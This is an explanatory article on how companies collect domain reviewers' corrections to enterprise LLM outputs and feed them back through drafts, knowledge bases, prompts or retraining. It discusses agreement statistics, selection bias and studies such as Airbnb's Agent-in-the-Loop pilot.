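# Domain reviewers' feedback as an alignment signal in enterprise LLM systems

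## What is reviewer feedback, and in what sense does it align a system?

Many companies run large language models (LLMs) on their own documents and workflows to answer customers, summarise patient records, check contracts or write code. They often ask domain reviewers, people with working knowledge of the subject, to accept, edit or reject the model's outputs, and they feed those judgments back into the system.

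Suppose a customer asks an online shop to take back headphones bought 40 days ago. The shop's AI assistant finds the returns page, which gives a 30-day limit, and drafts a refusal. The support employee knows that the shop extended the limit to 60 days for December orders, including this one. She rewrites a sentence and sends the reply. The software saves the draft, her version and a note that the returns page lacks the December rule, so that later answers can draw on them.

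*Converting inbound leads into customers at OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2025) describes an assistant that answers sales enquiries. During training, the team sent every draft back to sales representatives and used every correction as training data. OpenAI reports that accuracy rose from 60% to more than 98% within weeks, but it does not define accuracy. Its engineers were also building automated tests at the time, so the increase can't be attributed to the corrections alone.

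The employee's edit is a correction, meaning feedback that identifies what was wrong or supplies the right content. A thumbs-down would have been a bare rating. Acceptance is her decision to use or approve an output, with or without edits. The company has a feedback loop when such judgments change the system and reviewers then see the changed system's outputs.

The shop's assistant used retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which means it looked up a document before writing an answer. A wrong answer can therefore come from a gap in the documents as easily as from the model. *Agent-in-the-Loop* (Zhao, Zhang et al., 2025) describes an Airbnb pilot in which support staff flag such gaps as they work.

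Few companies can have a person read everything, so they also write their standards down. A rubric is a written list of criteria by which someone grades an output. An LLM judge is a language model that developers have prompted or trained to grade another model's outputs, often with a rubric in hand. OpenAI (2025), in *Improving support with every interaction at OpenAI*, reports that representatives on its own support desk flag strong and weak replies, which become automated tests that run continuously. The same system began by answering questions and now also handles refunds and invoices. That makes it an agent: a system in which a language model plans and takes a series of actions with tools. (Support departments also call their human staff "agents". Here the word always means software.)

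### How this differs from preference training

AI laboratories also train on human judgments, mainly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes three steps: train a model to follow instructions, collect human preferences and train a reward model on them, then optimise the language model against the reward model's scores. The classic example is OpenAI's InstructGPT, described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022). About 40 contractors wrote sample answers and ranked sets of four to nine outputs for the same prompt. The reward model, a separate network, learned to give each output a score, so that the difference between two scores is the log odds that a labeler prefers one output to the other. A reinforcement learning algorithm then adjusted the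 language model's weights to raise its outputs' scores, with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. Labelers preferred the outputs of the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. RLHF is now "just one piece of post-training", in Lambert's words, alongside instruction tuning and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

A company's reviewers differ from the people who judge outputs for AI laboratories. The shop asks its support employee for feedback because of her expertise, whereas OpenAI hired contractors through Upwork and Scale AI and generally told them to skip items that needed expertise they lacked. Laboratories still use crowd workers, and Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 lists preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing among their tasks.

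The support employee also judges drafts for live cases, with the customer's message in front of her, whereas InstructGPT's labelers could not see where anyone would use the answers they judged. Their prompts came from OpenAI's customers at large and ranged from brainstorming to summaries.

These cases also differ in whose standard applies. OpenAI's researchers wrote the labelers' instructions and settled edge cases with them in a shared chat room. Anthropic aims its post-training at the values in Claude's constitution, a document about how the model should behave in general. The employee applies a returns policy and what she has learned about how the shop treats people.

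Finally, the labelers' rankings changed the weights of a general-purpose model. A company can also retrain a model on corrections, but it may instead put them in a help article, a prompt, a rubric or a set of tests, which leaves the model unchanged.

Ouyang and colleagues distinguish their alignment work from ordinary fine-tuning on human data by its purpose. They note that such fine-tuning was already common in industry in 2022, but companies used it to make a model perform well on their own use case, while OpenAI wanted to advance the alignment of general-purpose models. The algorithms can be the same, since a company can run preference training on its own reviewers' choices. Enterprise review mostly has the older, more modest aim of good performance on a company's own use case.

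### What the reviewer approves, what policy requires, and what is correct

One might want a draft to have the reviewer's approval, comply with the organisation's policy, and be correct or good for the people it affects. These criteria are easy to confuse because they ordinarily coincide, but a company usually records only the reviewer's approval and assumes that the draft meets the other two.

When a reviewer is mistaken about the policy, her approval doesn't show that a response follows it. Had the employee not known about the December rule, she would have approved the refusal, and it would have been logged as a success. She might also depart from the policy on purpose, for example because everyone on her team quietly accepts returns that are a few days late. Her edit would then reflect the team's actual practice rather than the written policy.

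Complying with policy is also different from being correct. *Beyond Single-Policy* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a medical chatbot that may help with appointments but may not diagnose or give personalised medical advice. If it told a patient with diabetes exactly what to eat for lunch, the advice could be sound and still break the rule. *Evaluation and Benchmarking of LLM Agents* (2025), a survey, notes that an agent judged "correct" on a benchmark may fail in production because it violates company policy, for instance by opening confidential forecasts while preparing a financial report. A reply can also follow the returns page exactly and still mislead the customer because the page is out of date, or treat the customer badly because the policy requires it.

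Compliance is also hard to judge because several policies can govern one request. In 1,000 human-labeled cases from deployed chatbots, Liu and colleagues found that 47.6% involved more than one policy, and that those cases were about three times as error-prone as the rest. They then ran a controlled test in which they specified in advance what each reply must provide and avoid, and an LLM judge marked a reply wrong if it failed on either count. Five models made errors on 2% to 4% of requests when one policy applied at a time, and on 16% to 49% when the same requirements applied together. The 30 companies in the test were invented, so the exact rates may not carry over to real ones. The typical wrong reply met one requirement but broke another, either by including both required and forbidden content or by leaving out both. A busy reviewer who checks a draft against the one policy that comes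 to mind would probably miss some of these errors.

Some violations cannot be detected from the draft alone. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026) describes cases in which the deciding fact, such as who has permission to see a file, is stored in another company system and never reaches the model. A reviewer who sees only what the model saw also lacks that fact and cannot identify the violation.

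A single score often mixes these targets. The Airbnb pilot's measure of "response correctness", for example, combines factual accuracy with adherence to policy, as support staff judge them. It is sensible to track, but when it rises nobody can tell which component improved. An acceptance rate measures only approval, so anyone claiming compliance or correctness has to check those separately.

### Alignment with a local standard

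"Alignment" usually means that an AI system acts in line with human intentions or values. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) distinguishes intentions, desires and values, and points out that a system could match one but not another. For reviewer feedback, "alignment" has the narrower meaning that the system's outputs meet the standard a particular organisation applies to a particular kind of work.

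In *Aligned with Whom?*, Korinek and Balwit (2022) distinguish direct alignment from social alignment. A system is directly aligned when it pursues goals consistent with those of its operator, whatever the side effects on others. Social alignment takes into account the welfare of everyone the system affects. In one of their examples, a developer builds a recommendation model to maximise engagement on a social network, learns that it sharply increases political polarization, and carries on. The model is directly aligned because it does what its operator wants, but it is not socially aligned.

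They also break direct alignment into three steps, each of which can go wrong. The operator has to work out its goals, convey them to the system, and get the system to turn them into the right actions. Reviewer feedback helps with the first two at once. The shop had not noticed that its returns page was incomplete until an employee corrected a draft, and the same correction supplied the missing rule. But enterprise review adds another step, because the shop has delegated the judgment to the employee. The system therefore receives her interpretation of what the shop wants.

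A local standard is narrower than good general conduct because it leaves out people whose interests the organisation does not weigh. Ouyang and colleagues noted that OpenAI's customers "may not be optimizing for end users' well-being" and might, for example, want a model that keeps people on a platform as long as possible. Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, describe such systems as "locally aligned" with the operator but misaligned with the interests of broader society. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) argues that success at one level does not guarantee success at the next, even when the target is clear.

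The standard also covers only the work that reviewers judge. A company can learn little from a thousand corrected refund replies about whether the same model would help someone write malware or mislead an auditor. To prevent such behavior, it relies mostly on the laboratory that trained the model.

Fitting a system to reviewers' feedback can reasonably be called alignment if we specify what the system is aligned to. The objection that this is just quality control has some merit, but laboratory training also fits a model to particular people. Ouyang and colleagues write that InstructGPT follows the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their labelers and researchers, rather than any broader notion of "human values". They claim only that their technique can align a model to a specific reference group for a specific application, and a returns desk fits that description.

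### Measuring whether reviewers agree

All of this assumes that reviewers share a standard the system can fit. If two employees would judge the same draft differently, what the system learns depends on which of them reviewed it. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) note in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* that methods based on human feedback assume that people's judgments, suitably combined, give a valid signal, and that researchers rarely test this. The test is inter-rater agreement, the extent to which different reviewers give the same item the same judgment.

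Percent agreement, the share of items on which two reviewers match, is the obvious measure and a misleading one. Suppose two reviewers each judge the same 100 drafts:

| | B accepts | B rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A accepts | 80 | 7 | 87 |
| A rejects | 7 | 6 | 13 |
| Total | 87 | 13 | 100 |

The two reviewers agree on 86 of 100 drafts, but chance alone would produce about 77% agreement. Each reviewer accepts 87% of drafts. If both did so at random, they would both accept 0.87 × 0.87 = 75.7% of the time and both reject 0.13 × 0.13 = 1.7% of the time.

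Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It takes the agreement beyond chance and divides it by the most that was possible beyond chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Here that is (0.86 − 0.774) / (1 − 0.774), or about 0.38. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. B rejected only 6 of the 13 drafts that A rejected, so the low value reflects real disagreement on the drafts where review matters most.

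The same 86% agreement can produce a much higher kappa. If both reviewers had accepted 43 drafts, both had rejected 43, and each had accepted 7 that the other rejected, chance agreement would be 50% and kappa 0.72. Raw percentages from different settings are therefore not comparable. InstructGPT's labelers agreed with each other about 73% of the time when choosing the better of two outputs. If we ignore ties, chance agreement on that task is about 50%, and their kappa would be roughly 0.45.

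Cohen's kappa measures agreement between two reviewers who sort items into categories. Krippendorff's alpha also works with any number of reviewers, with items that some of them skipped, and with ordered or numerical scales, where small disagreements count less than large ones. Alpha equals 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. For the 100 drafts above, it also comes to about 0.38. Alpha is negative when reviewers disagree more than expected by chance, as happened on one factor when Jafari and colleagues had three psychiatrists rate chatbot answers.

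Raw and corrected figures can differ widely in real data. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026), three experts answered multiple-choice questions about cancer research papers. At least two of the three agreed on 92% of the items, yet alpha was only 0.34. The researchers concluded that alpha obscured broad consensus and devised their own measures. That conclusion may give the 92% too much weight, because at least two of three people must agree on any question with two options.

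For numerical scores, such as a 1-to-5 rating for helpfulness, researchers often use the intraclass correlation (ICC). It estimates how much of the variation in scores comes from real differences between the items rather than from differences between reviewers or from noise. Jafari and colleagues cite 0.40 as the minimum that researchers typically consider acceptable. Like kappa, the ICC depends on which items the reviewers scored. If nearly all the drafts are about equally good, the ICC can be low even when the reviewers' scores are close together, because little of the variation comes from real differences between the drafts.

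## How do companies collect corrections from reviewers?

Reviewers can agree or disagree only about the questions a company asks them, and companies ask different questions. The employee in the headphones case could click a thumbs-down, pick the better of two drafts, rewrite the reply, explain what was wrong with it, or report that the returns page lacks the December rule. Each would give the shop different information about the same mistake.

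| Form of feedback | What the shop learns | What it still doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Rating | The employee disliked the draft | Whether the fault lies in the facts, the tone or the documents |
| Choice between two drafts | Which draft she thinks is better | Whether either is fit to send |
| Edit | The wording she was willing to send | Why she changed it, and whether she fixed everything |
| Written reason | What she thinks is wrong | Whether she is right, and whether the point applies to other cases |
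| Missing-knowledge flag | Which document or rule the system lacked | Whether the model would have used it properly |

### What a company can learn from each form

Few people rate answers, even when it takes only one click. *Adaptive Data Flywheel* (Shukla, Knowles and colleagues, 2025) describes an assistant that answers NVIDIA employees' questions about benefits, policies and IT. In three months it received 729 thumbs up and 495 thumbs down. It was getting about 2,000 questions a week from about 800 people, so if that volume held, users rated roughly one answer in 20.

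The ratings also didn't show what had caused a bad answer, so the engineers had to find out. One employee asked how many vacation days NVIDIA Canada gives, and the assistant replied that it didn't have enough information. It had sent the question to the component for public holidays instead of the one for company policies, which the employee could not have known from the answer. The engineers traced 26 of the 495 thumbs-down to routing mistakes like this one. After reading about half of the sample, they estimated that another 3% came from a step that rewords questions before the search. They put the remaining 91.5% in a category called "other errors".

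A choice between two drafts is more informative for training, because it shows the model a better and a worse answer to the same question. But the choice only ranks the two drafts. If both wrongly refuse the refund, the employee will probably pick the politer one, and the shop will then have a training example in which the preferred answer is wrong.

Edits come from work that people are doing anyway. Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026), in *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, point out that a single edit contains three kinds of feedback. Call the situation x, the model's draft y and the edited version y′. A developer can then:

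- train the model to produce y′ when it sees x;
- treat the pair as a preference for y′ over y;
- count the changes between y and y′, and train the model to produce drafts that need fewer of them.

Training a model to imitate a reviewer's edited draft makes sense if that draft is good, but people often stop editing once a draft is good enough, and the best answer may still be far from what they sent. Treating the original and edited drafts as a preference pair assumes only that the edit was an improvement, so it works better with half-finished edits. Counting changes assumes that worse drafts need more editing, which is often false. Changing "30 days" to "60 days" alters one character and can decide whether a customer gets a refund, while rewording a greeting may change a dozen words without affecting anything important.

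A draft sent unchanged counts as needing no edits, whether the reviewer checked it carefully or was in a hurry. Misra and colleagues assume that edits are reasonably good because the people making them need the result. That is plausible for a support employee whose name is on the reply, but it remains an assumption because the researchers tested their methods on simulated users.

Written reasons can identify the fault directly, but they are scarce. Intel runs a large internal question-answering system and asks users for a comment when they dislike an answer. In *Enhancing LLMs through human feedback*, Pelc, Kamhi and colleagues (2025) had 210 such comments from a year of use, and they used an LLM to separate factual corrections from guidance on style and structure. One user wrote that a manufacturer uses only two of the three models the assistant had listed, which is a fact the system can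 store. Another complained that an answer should at least have pointed to the right entry in the issue tracker, which is guidance on how to write answers.

Pelc and colleagues' system gives every retrieved comment the same weight, regardless of who wrote it or how old it is. They list this as a limitation, and it seems a serious one for a company that asks experts for feedback because they know more than other users.

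Many comments contain nothing that would help with a later question. Hazoom, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Iterate Until Retrieved*, studied feedback on two assistants that business customers use for product support. An LLM sorted a sample of 5,000 feedback events by whether each was concrete enough to yield a reusable factual statement for the company's knowledge base. In the sample, 42.3% of the feedback on the chat assistant met this standard, as did 21.5% of the feedback on the assistant that reads support tickets. The rest included remarks like "not helpful", complaints about tone, and points that mattered only in one conversation. The LLM matched human labels on 96.7% of a separate set.

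### Airbnb's pilot, step by step

Zhao and colleagues collected several of these forms in one system at Airbnb, called Agent-in-the-Loop, where the "agent" is a human support employee. Previously, Airbnb's annotators labeled logged and simulated conversations offline with spreadsheets and a labeling tool, other people checked the results, and a model update took three months.

In the pilot, 40 support employees labeled cases while they were handling them. They served US customers over a messaging channel where a reply could take hours, and they labeled more than 5,000 cases, about 11 per person per day. Each case had four steps:

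1. **Preference.** The employee saw two draft replies in random order and marked one as slightly better, better or significantly better.
2. **Adoption.** She recorded whether she would use the draft, and wrote down why.
3. **Relevance.** She scored whether the documents behind the draft were relevant to the case.
4. **Missing knowledge.** She flagged any policy or unrecorded practice that she relied on and the system had not found.

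A human expert and an LLM then checked whether the labels contradicted what the employee had done. For example, an employee might prefer one draft but send the other, or reject a draft for its formatting but use the same formatting in her own reply. She might apply a cancellation policy but mark the policy's page as irrelevant, or quote a refund amount without flagging that the system didn't have it.

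The share of labels that passed this check was higher in the pilot than in the offline process:

| Step | Offline | During live work |
|---|---|---|
| Preference | 0.635 | 0.832 |
| Adoption | 0.721 | 0.775 |
| Document relevance | 0.436 | 0.923 |

These figures, which Zhao and colleagues call agreement, measure whether an employee's labels are consistent with her own reply. They don't measure inter-rater agreement, which is whether a second expert would have given the same labels. Suppose an employee who has never heard of the December rule prefers the draft that refuses the refund, adopts it, marks the returns page as relevant and sends the refusal. Her labels are consistent with her reply, but the customer gets the wrong answer.

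Some of the increase probably also comes from the design, because someone who labels a case while answering it knows what she is about to send, unlike an annotator reading old logs. The gain for preferences is also less certain than it looks. In a later test with the same tool and about 2,000 cases, the preference step scored only about 67%, much closer to the offline figure than to 0.832.

The LLM's checks cost less than the expert's, so it matters how well the two match. The paper reports a correlation above 0.90, but it supports this with average scores for each step, which can move together even if the LLM and the expert flag different cases. The two also differed by almost 13 points on one step.

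### What the labels improved

Airbnb used the labels to retrain three models: one that searches for documents, one that ranks them and one that writes the reply. It trained on the earlier 90% of the data and tested on the most recent 10%.

| Measure | Original system | Retrained on offline labels | Retrained on live labels | Relative gain, live over original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall@75 | 0.634 | 0.670 | 0.708 | 11.7% |
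| Precision@8 | 0.357 | 0.394 | 0.410 | 14.8% |
| Helpfulness | 0.658 | 0.691 | 0.713 | 8.4% |
| Citation overlap | 0.097 | 0.112 | 0.134 | 38.1% |
| Response correctness | 0.851 | 0.868 | 0.882 | 3.6% |

Recall@75 is the share of all relevant documents that appear among the first 75 the system finds. Precision@8 is the share of the top eight that are relevant. Citation overlap is the number of sources that both the model and a person cited, divided by the number that either cited. If the model cites a and b while the person cites a, c and d, the overlap is 1/4. The 38% gain in citation overlap is relative, equal to a rise of under four percentage points, and the model still mostly cited different sources from people.

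For a company deciding how to collect feedback, the most important comparison is between live and offline labels. Retraining on offline labels accounted for about half of the gain in recall and more than half of the gain in helpfulness. Collecting labels during live work added another 3.8 points of recall and 2.2 points of helpfulness, but the test cases also came from the live process, which may have favored the models trained on live labels. The clearer benefit of live collection is speed, because updates took weeks instead of months.

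People also compared the replies directly and preferred the retrained system's 60% of the time and the original's 33%, with no preference in the rest. The rate at which support staff adopted drafts rose by 4.5%.

Before training, an LLM removed labels that looked inconsistent or were attached to replies that ignored their instructions. It discarded 14.3% of the examples for the search and ranking models and 34.5% of those for the writing model. Without this filter, recall fell from 0.708 to 0.670 and citation overlap from 0.131 to 0.112, while the other measures hardly changed. Both lower figures are the same as those for offline labels, so on these numbers, the advantage of live labels in recall and citations depended on filtering.

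**Preference and adoption.** In another test, Airbnb trained the writing model only on pairs where an employee had marked one draft as better or significantly better. Helpfulness rose from 0.694 to 0.766, but citation overlap fell from 0.123 to 0.109. The team then kept only the pairs where the employee had also adopted the preferred draft. Citation overlap rose to 0.137, but helpfulness fell to 0.718, losing two thirds of its earlier gain. A likely explanation is that people can prefer a draft because it reads well but decline to send it because its support is weak.

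In many support channels, employees can't stop to fill in four labels during a conversation, so Zhao and colleagues tested whether they could do it afterwards. The delay made almost no difference to consistency for preference, adoption and relevance. For missing knowledge, consistency was 76.5% when employees labeled immediately and 63.9% when they labeled afterwards, as one would expect if people soon forget which page or rule they relied on. Zhao and colleagues recommend asking for missing knowledge immediately and leaving the other labels until later.

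Labeling also takes reviewers a median of between one and two minutes per step. The medians for the four steps add up to nearly six minutes per case, or about an hour a day at 11 cases a day. The paper reports that participants stayed as productive as colleagues who did no labeling, but a company expanding the program would have to make room for that hour in reviewers' workdays.

The benefit also depended on the model. When the team repeated the training with other models, the helpfulness score rose from 0.379 to 0.606 for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, but only from 0.632 to 0.644 for a 70-billion-parameter one. Companies now use much stronger models, so they may see less improvement in how well replies read. The gains in document search seem more likely to persist, because even a very capable model has to find Airbnb's own policies.

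The pilot was short, covered only English and involved 40 people, so it can't show whether employees would keep labeling carefully for a year. Its helpfulness score also came from two models, one that Airbnb had trained on its experts' preferences and GPT-4 with prompts that encoded Airbnb's criteria. Each agreed with the experts about 80% of the time. That error rate is high for measuring a five-point improvement, although the human comparisons point in the same direction.

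### Reviewed outputs are rarely typical

As part of their job, Airbnb's employees labeled the cases they handled. But most feedback is voluntary or is given on cases that look difficult, which distorts any quality figure a company calculates from it.

Suppose the shop's assistant writes 900 routine drafts, 5% of which are wrong, and 100 hard ones, 40% of which are wrong. Staff review 10% of the routine drafts and 80% of the hard ones.

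| | Drafts | Wrong | Reviewed | Wrong among reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 900 | 45 | 90 | 4.5 |
| Hard | 100 | 40 | 80 | 32 |
| Total | 1,000 | 85 | 170 | 36.5 |

(The 4.5 is an average over many such batches.) The error rate among reviewed drafts is 36.5/170, or 21.5%, while the true rate across all drafts is 8.5%. The rates differ even though the reviewers made no mistakes, because hard drafts make up nearly half of the reviewed drafts but only a tenth of all drafts.

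Inverse-propensity weighting corrects for this by counting each reviewed draft as 1 divided by its chance of review. A routine draft had a 10% chance, so it stands for 10 drafts. A hard one had an 80% chance, so it stands for 1.25:

estimated error rate = (4.5 × 10 + 32 × 1.25) / (90 × 10 + 80 × 1.25) = 85 / 1,000 = 8.5%

The method recovers the exact true rate because, within each group, staff were as likely to review a correct draft as a wrong one. That condition often fails. Suppose customers complain about wrong answers, so staff review 40% of the wrong routine drafts and 10% of the correct ones. About 17% of the reviewed routine drafts would then be wrong, although the rate among all routine drafts is still 5%. Weighting by group would give an overall error rate of 19.7%, more than twice the true rate.

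Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, tested inverse-propensity weighting at Cisco with simulated feedback. They took about 10,000 model answers that GPT-4 had already scored, of which 62.5% counted as good, and grouped them into 18 topics. They then simulated users who rate some answers and ignore the rest. When only the topic affected who responded, the weighted estimate was within 0.2 percentage points of the true share of good answers. When dissatisfied users could be up to ten times as likely to respond as satisfied ones, the estimate from raw ratings was 26%. Weighting raised it to 38%, still about 25 points too low.

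Better statistics alone can't recover the share of good answers from thumbs-up and thumbs-down counts, because the counts don't show how often satisfied and dissatisfied users respond. Suppose 1,000 answers receive 40 thumbs up and 40 thumbs down. Half the answers could be good, with 8% of both satisfied and dissatisfied users responding. Or 80% could be good, with 5% of satisfied users and 20% of dissatisfied users responding. Two counts aren't enough to determine three unknowns (the share of good answers and the two response rates).

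Morandi and Viswanathan get around this by assuming that about 7% of satisfied users use the buttons, and that dissatisfied users do so about two and a half times as often. Their estimate was then off by 4 to 13 points across all the conditions they tried. In the main test, the 95% interval ran from 38% to 72%, which reflects the real uncertainty but is too wide for a company to judge whether last month's update helped. The assumed 7% is also the midpoint of the range from which they drew the simulated response rates, so a company guessing its own users' response rates should expect a less accurate estimate.

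A company with its own reviewers can more simply have them check a random sample. If the shop's employees reviewed 200 drafts chosen at random, they would estimate an 8.5% error rate to within about four points either way, without assuming anything about who responds. Morandi and Viswanathan similarly recommend checking their method against a small set of outputs with known quality. The lopsided reviews are still useful as a source of corrections. The assistant most needs corrections on hard cases, so it makes sense to collect more there and measure quality separately.

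### Could a model have found the mistakes by itself?

Collecting corrections is expensive, and some evidence suggested that a good model could improve its answers equally well without them. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, searched public chatbot logs for follow-up messages in which users complained about an answer or asked for a fix. They had a stronger model, GPT-4o-mini, write two new answers to the original question, one that took the complaint into account and one that did not. A reward model then chose between them.

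Answers written with feedback lost to answers written without it, winning 48% of comparisons when the reward model could see the complaint and 19% when it could not. Training gave mixed results. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on the answers with feedback scored 6.86 on a benchmark of short questions, against 6.38 for one trained on the answers without it, but it scored 23.4 against 28.0 on a benchmark of longer, harder requests. Liu and colleagues also found that people sometimes praise a chatbot for complying with a harmful request, so positive feedback isn't always something to reinforce.

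Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, argue that these comparisons measured the wrong thing. They started with good answers to 500 difficult questions, mostly about code and mathematics. A model then planted one error in each answer, in four different ways: swapping cause and effect, replacing a name, reversing a condition or deleting a crucial detail. In one example, it deleted the words that limited a database command to removing inactive users. A larger and a smaller model then tried to improve each flawed answer, once with a short user-style comment explaining the fix and once without.

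| Share of problems fixed | Without feedback | With feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Planted errors, larger model | 86.3% | 95.6% |
| Planted errors, smaller model | 49.2% | 80.8% |
| Real complaints, larger model | 70% | 89% |
| Real complaints, smaller model | 26% | 53% |

The larger model was Google's Gemini 3 Flash, which had also planted the errors, and the smaller one was Qwen3-8B. The real complaints came from 1,000 cases in public chat logs. More specific feedback helped more. On planted errors, saying only that the answer was wrong added about 3 points for the larger model and 10 for the smaller one. Naming the problem without giving the solution added about 6 and 17, and explaining the fix added 9 and 32. This is some of the most direct evidence that a correction helps a model more than a thumbs-down does.

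Don-Yehiya and colleagues then asked a strong LLM judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, which of the two improved answers was better overall. For the larger model's repairs of planted errors, the judge preferred the version without feedback 38% of the time and the version with feedback 27% of the time, and called the rest ties. On real complaints, it preferred the version without feedback by 55% to 33%. For the smaller model's repairs of planted errors, however, it preferred the version with feedback by 51% to 34%.

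A judge could reasonably prefer the version without feedback if both versions had fixed the problem, so the researchers looked only at cases where feedback led to a fix and the other version failed. The judge picked the larger model's corrected answer just 55% of the time on planted errors and 34% on real complaints. The versions without feedback contained more changes to style and formatting, and the researchers think the judge was rewarding polish.

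The experiment makes a good case that the earlier comparisons undervalued feedback, but the title goes too far in claiming that LLMs "can not detect" the signal. The larger model repaired 86% of the planted errors without help. When the judge compared an original answer with a copy that differed only in the planted error, it chose the original at least 96% of the time. The judge could evidently recognise these errors, but it often missed them when the answers also differed in other ways.

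The results on real complaints are weaker. An LLM judged whether each new answer had addressed the complaint, which favors answers written by someone who had read the complaint. When humans checked these judgments, agreement (kappa) was 0.81 for planted errors but only 0.24 for real complaints. The 34% figure depends on these judgments, so it is weak evidence.

Neither study involved domain reviewers, so both probably understate how much feedback helps inside a company. A capable model can often find a reversed condition in code by rereading it, but the shop's assistant could not have found the December extension that way because the rule wasn't in its documents. An LLM judge without the rule would also have no basis for rating the corrected reply higher, and might well favor the refusal that matches the returns page. A company that uses such a judge to test whether corrections help therefore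 needs to give it the corrections too.

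## How does a correction change later outputs?

Once the support employee has pointed out the December rule, the shop can put the correction in the reply she is working on, the documents the assistant searches, a memory or prompt that the model reads before answering, or the model's weights. The choice determines how soon the assistant stops refusing December returns, which other answers change, and whether the shop can undo the change if the employee was wrong.

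| Where the correction goes | When it takes effect | What it affects | Can people inspect and undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current draft | Immediately | One reply | Yes, the reviewer sees the whole change |
| Knowledge base | Once someone approves it and the search index includes it | Every question for which the system finds the entry | Yes, they can read, rewrite or delete the entry |
| Memory or prompt | From the next question | Similar cases (memory) or all cases (a general prompt) | Yes, though it is harder to predict how many stored comments will interact |
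| Model weights | After the next training run | Potentially every output | They can only go back to an earlier version, which also loses everything else learned since |

### The current draft

The employee could send the model a message about the 60-day limit and let it write a new reply. Or she could correct the sentence herself, delete whatever followed from the mistake, and have the model continue from there. *In-Place Feedback* (Choi, Lee et al., 2025) compared these approaches. When a reviewer sends a message, the wrong draft stays in the conversation and the model has to work out which passage to change. It may repeat the mistake or introduce an error into a part that was right. It may also change "30 days" to "60 days" and still refuse the refund.

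Choi and colleagues tested five open models, with 4 to 70 billion parameters, on mathematics, science, coding and logic problems. Software gave the feedback in place of a human expert. On most tasks, GPT-5-mini looked at the correct answer and pointed out the earliest serious error. Editing in place gave higher accuracy than sending messages on all five benchmarks. On difficult science questions, the accuracy of Google's small Gemma model rose from 5.6% to 27.0% after nine rounds of messages, compared with 53.2% with in-place edits.

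The researchers also tried sending the edited draft back as a message, with the old conversation still attached. On the science questions this reached 51.6%, so nearly all of the gain came from making the exact change instead of describing it. On hard mathematics with a Qwen model, this method did no better than ordinary messages (about 86%), while in-place editing reached 92.8%, so the benefit there came from removing the old conversation.

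In a user study, 15 people who had each written at least one research paper revised a model's summaries of papers they knew. They rated direct editing above sending messages to the model on all five questions, with the biggest difference in fatigue. Each message produced a whole new draft, which they had to reread in case the model had undone something they'd already accepted. They gave the highest ratings to a mode that allowed both. Many restructured a summary with messages and then polished it by hand, and some found direct editing of little help when they didn't know how to fix a passage themselves.

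Current models are much stronger than the ones in these tests and probably follow messages more reliably, so the accuracy gap may be smaller now. Most commercial providers didn't let users continue a response from edited text. The finding about fatigue seems more likely to still hold, because a reviewer who is responsible for a reply has to check any new draft, whichever model wrote it.

Neither approach helps the next customer, though. When the employee closes the case, the returns page still lacks the December rule.

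### A new entry in the knowledge base

A company can add a reviewer's rule to the documents its assistant searches, but the rule affects later answers only if the assistant finds it. This is difficult because the median company studied by Hazoom and colleagues has about 450,000 documents, and later users describe the same problem in different words. Their method, Iterative Nugget Optimization (INO), tests and rewrites each new entry until the company's assistant can find it.

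In their main example, a user asked why an analyst couldn't reset a teammate's password from the admin panel. The assistant replied that anyone with access to the panel could do so. The user marked this wrong and commented that in version 8.2 of the portal only the Workspace Owner can reset passwords, while analysts can view but not reset. INO handles such a comment in five steps:

1. An LLM checks whether the comment contains a reusable fact. As noted earlier, most of the feedback on both assistants fails this test.
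2. The LLM writes a short entry with a title and one to three sentences, limited here to version 8.2. It also adds five sample questions and phrases that later users might search for.
3. The system puts the entry in the search index and asks the assistant the original question and three to five rewordings that don't appear in the entry. To pass, the assistant must find and cite the entry every time. In the example it failed on "user reset isn't working for my team lead", because a general article about resetting your own password ranked higher.
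4. Another LLM call examines the failed question, the competing article and the assistant's answer, then rewrites the entry. The new version specifies "another user's" password and contrasts this with resetting your own. It passed on the next attempt. INO allows three rounds, and 56% of the entries in the main test passed in the first.
5. An administrator or the owner of that part of the knowledge base approves the entry, unless the company has turned on automatic publication. The entry keeps a record of the comment, the question and the date.

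The revised password entry illustrates why approval matters. It describes the reset action as hidden from analysts, but one of its new sample phrases describes the action as greyed out. The user's comment mentioned neither detail. They may have come from the context the model received, since INO instructs it not to add facts beyond that context and the correction, or from the researchers' light paraphrasing of the example for publication. Still, an owner who approved the entry because the original comment was right could easily miss these details.

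Hazoom and colleagues compared INO with simpler entries on 110 real past questions to the chat assistant and on 160 support tickets:

| | Plain entry | Entry with sample questions | INO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past questions: entry found | 52.3% | 72.9% | 77.3% |
| Past questions: entry cited | 41.3% | 58.9% | 68.1% |
| Tickets: entry found | 35.1% | 63.3% | 78.2% |
| Tickets: entry cited | 29.7% | 58.5% | 70.4% |
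| Cost per correction | about $0.01 | about $0.01 | about $0.31 |

On chat questions, most of the improvement in retrieval came from the sample questions, which add almost nothing to the cost. Testing and rewriting mattered more for tickets, which are long and often cover several problems. The new entries also rarely came up for unrelated questions. The assistant retrieved a new entry for 20 of 1,400 random customer questions, and the researchers judged all 20 to be about the topic of the correction.

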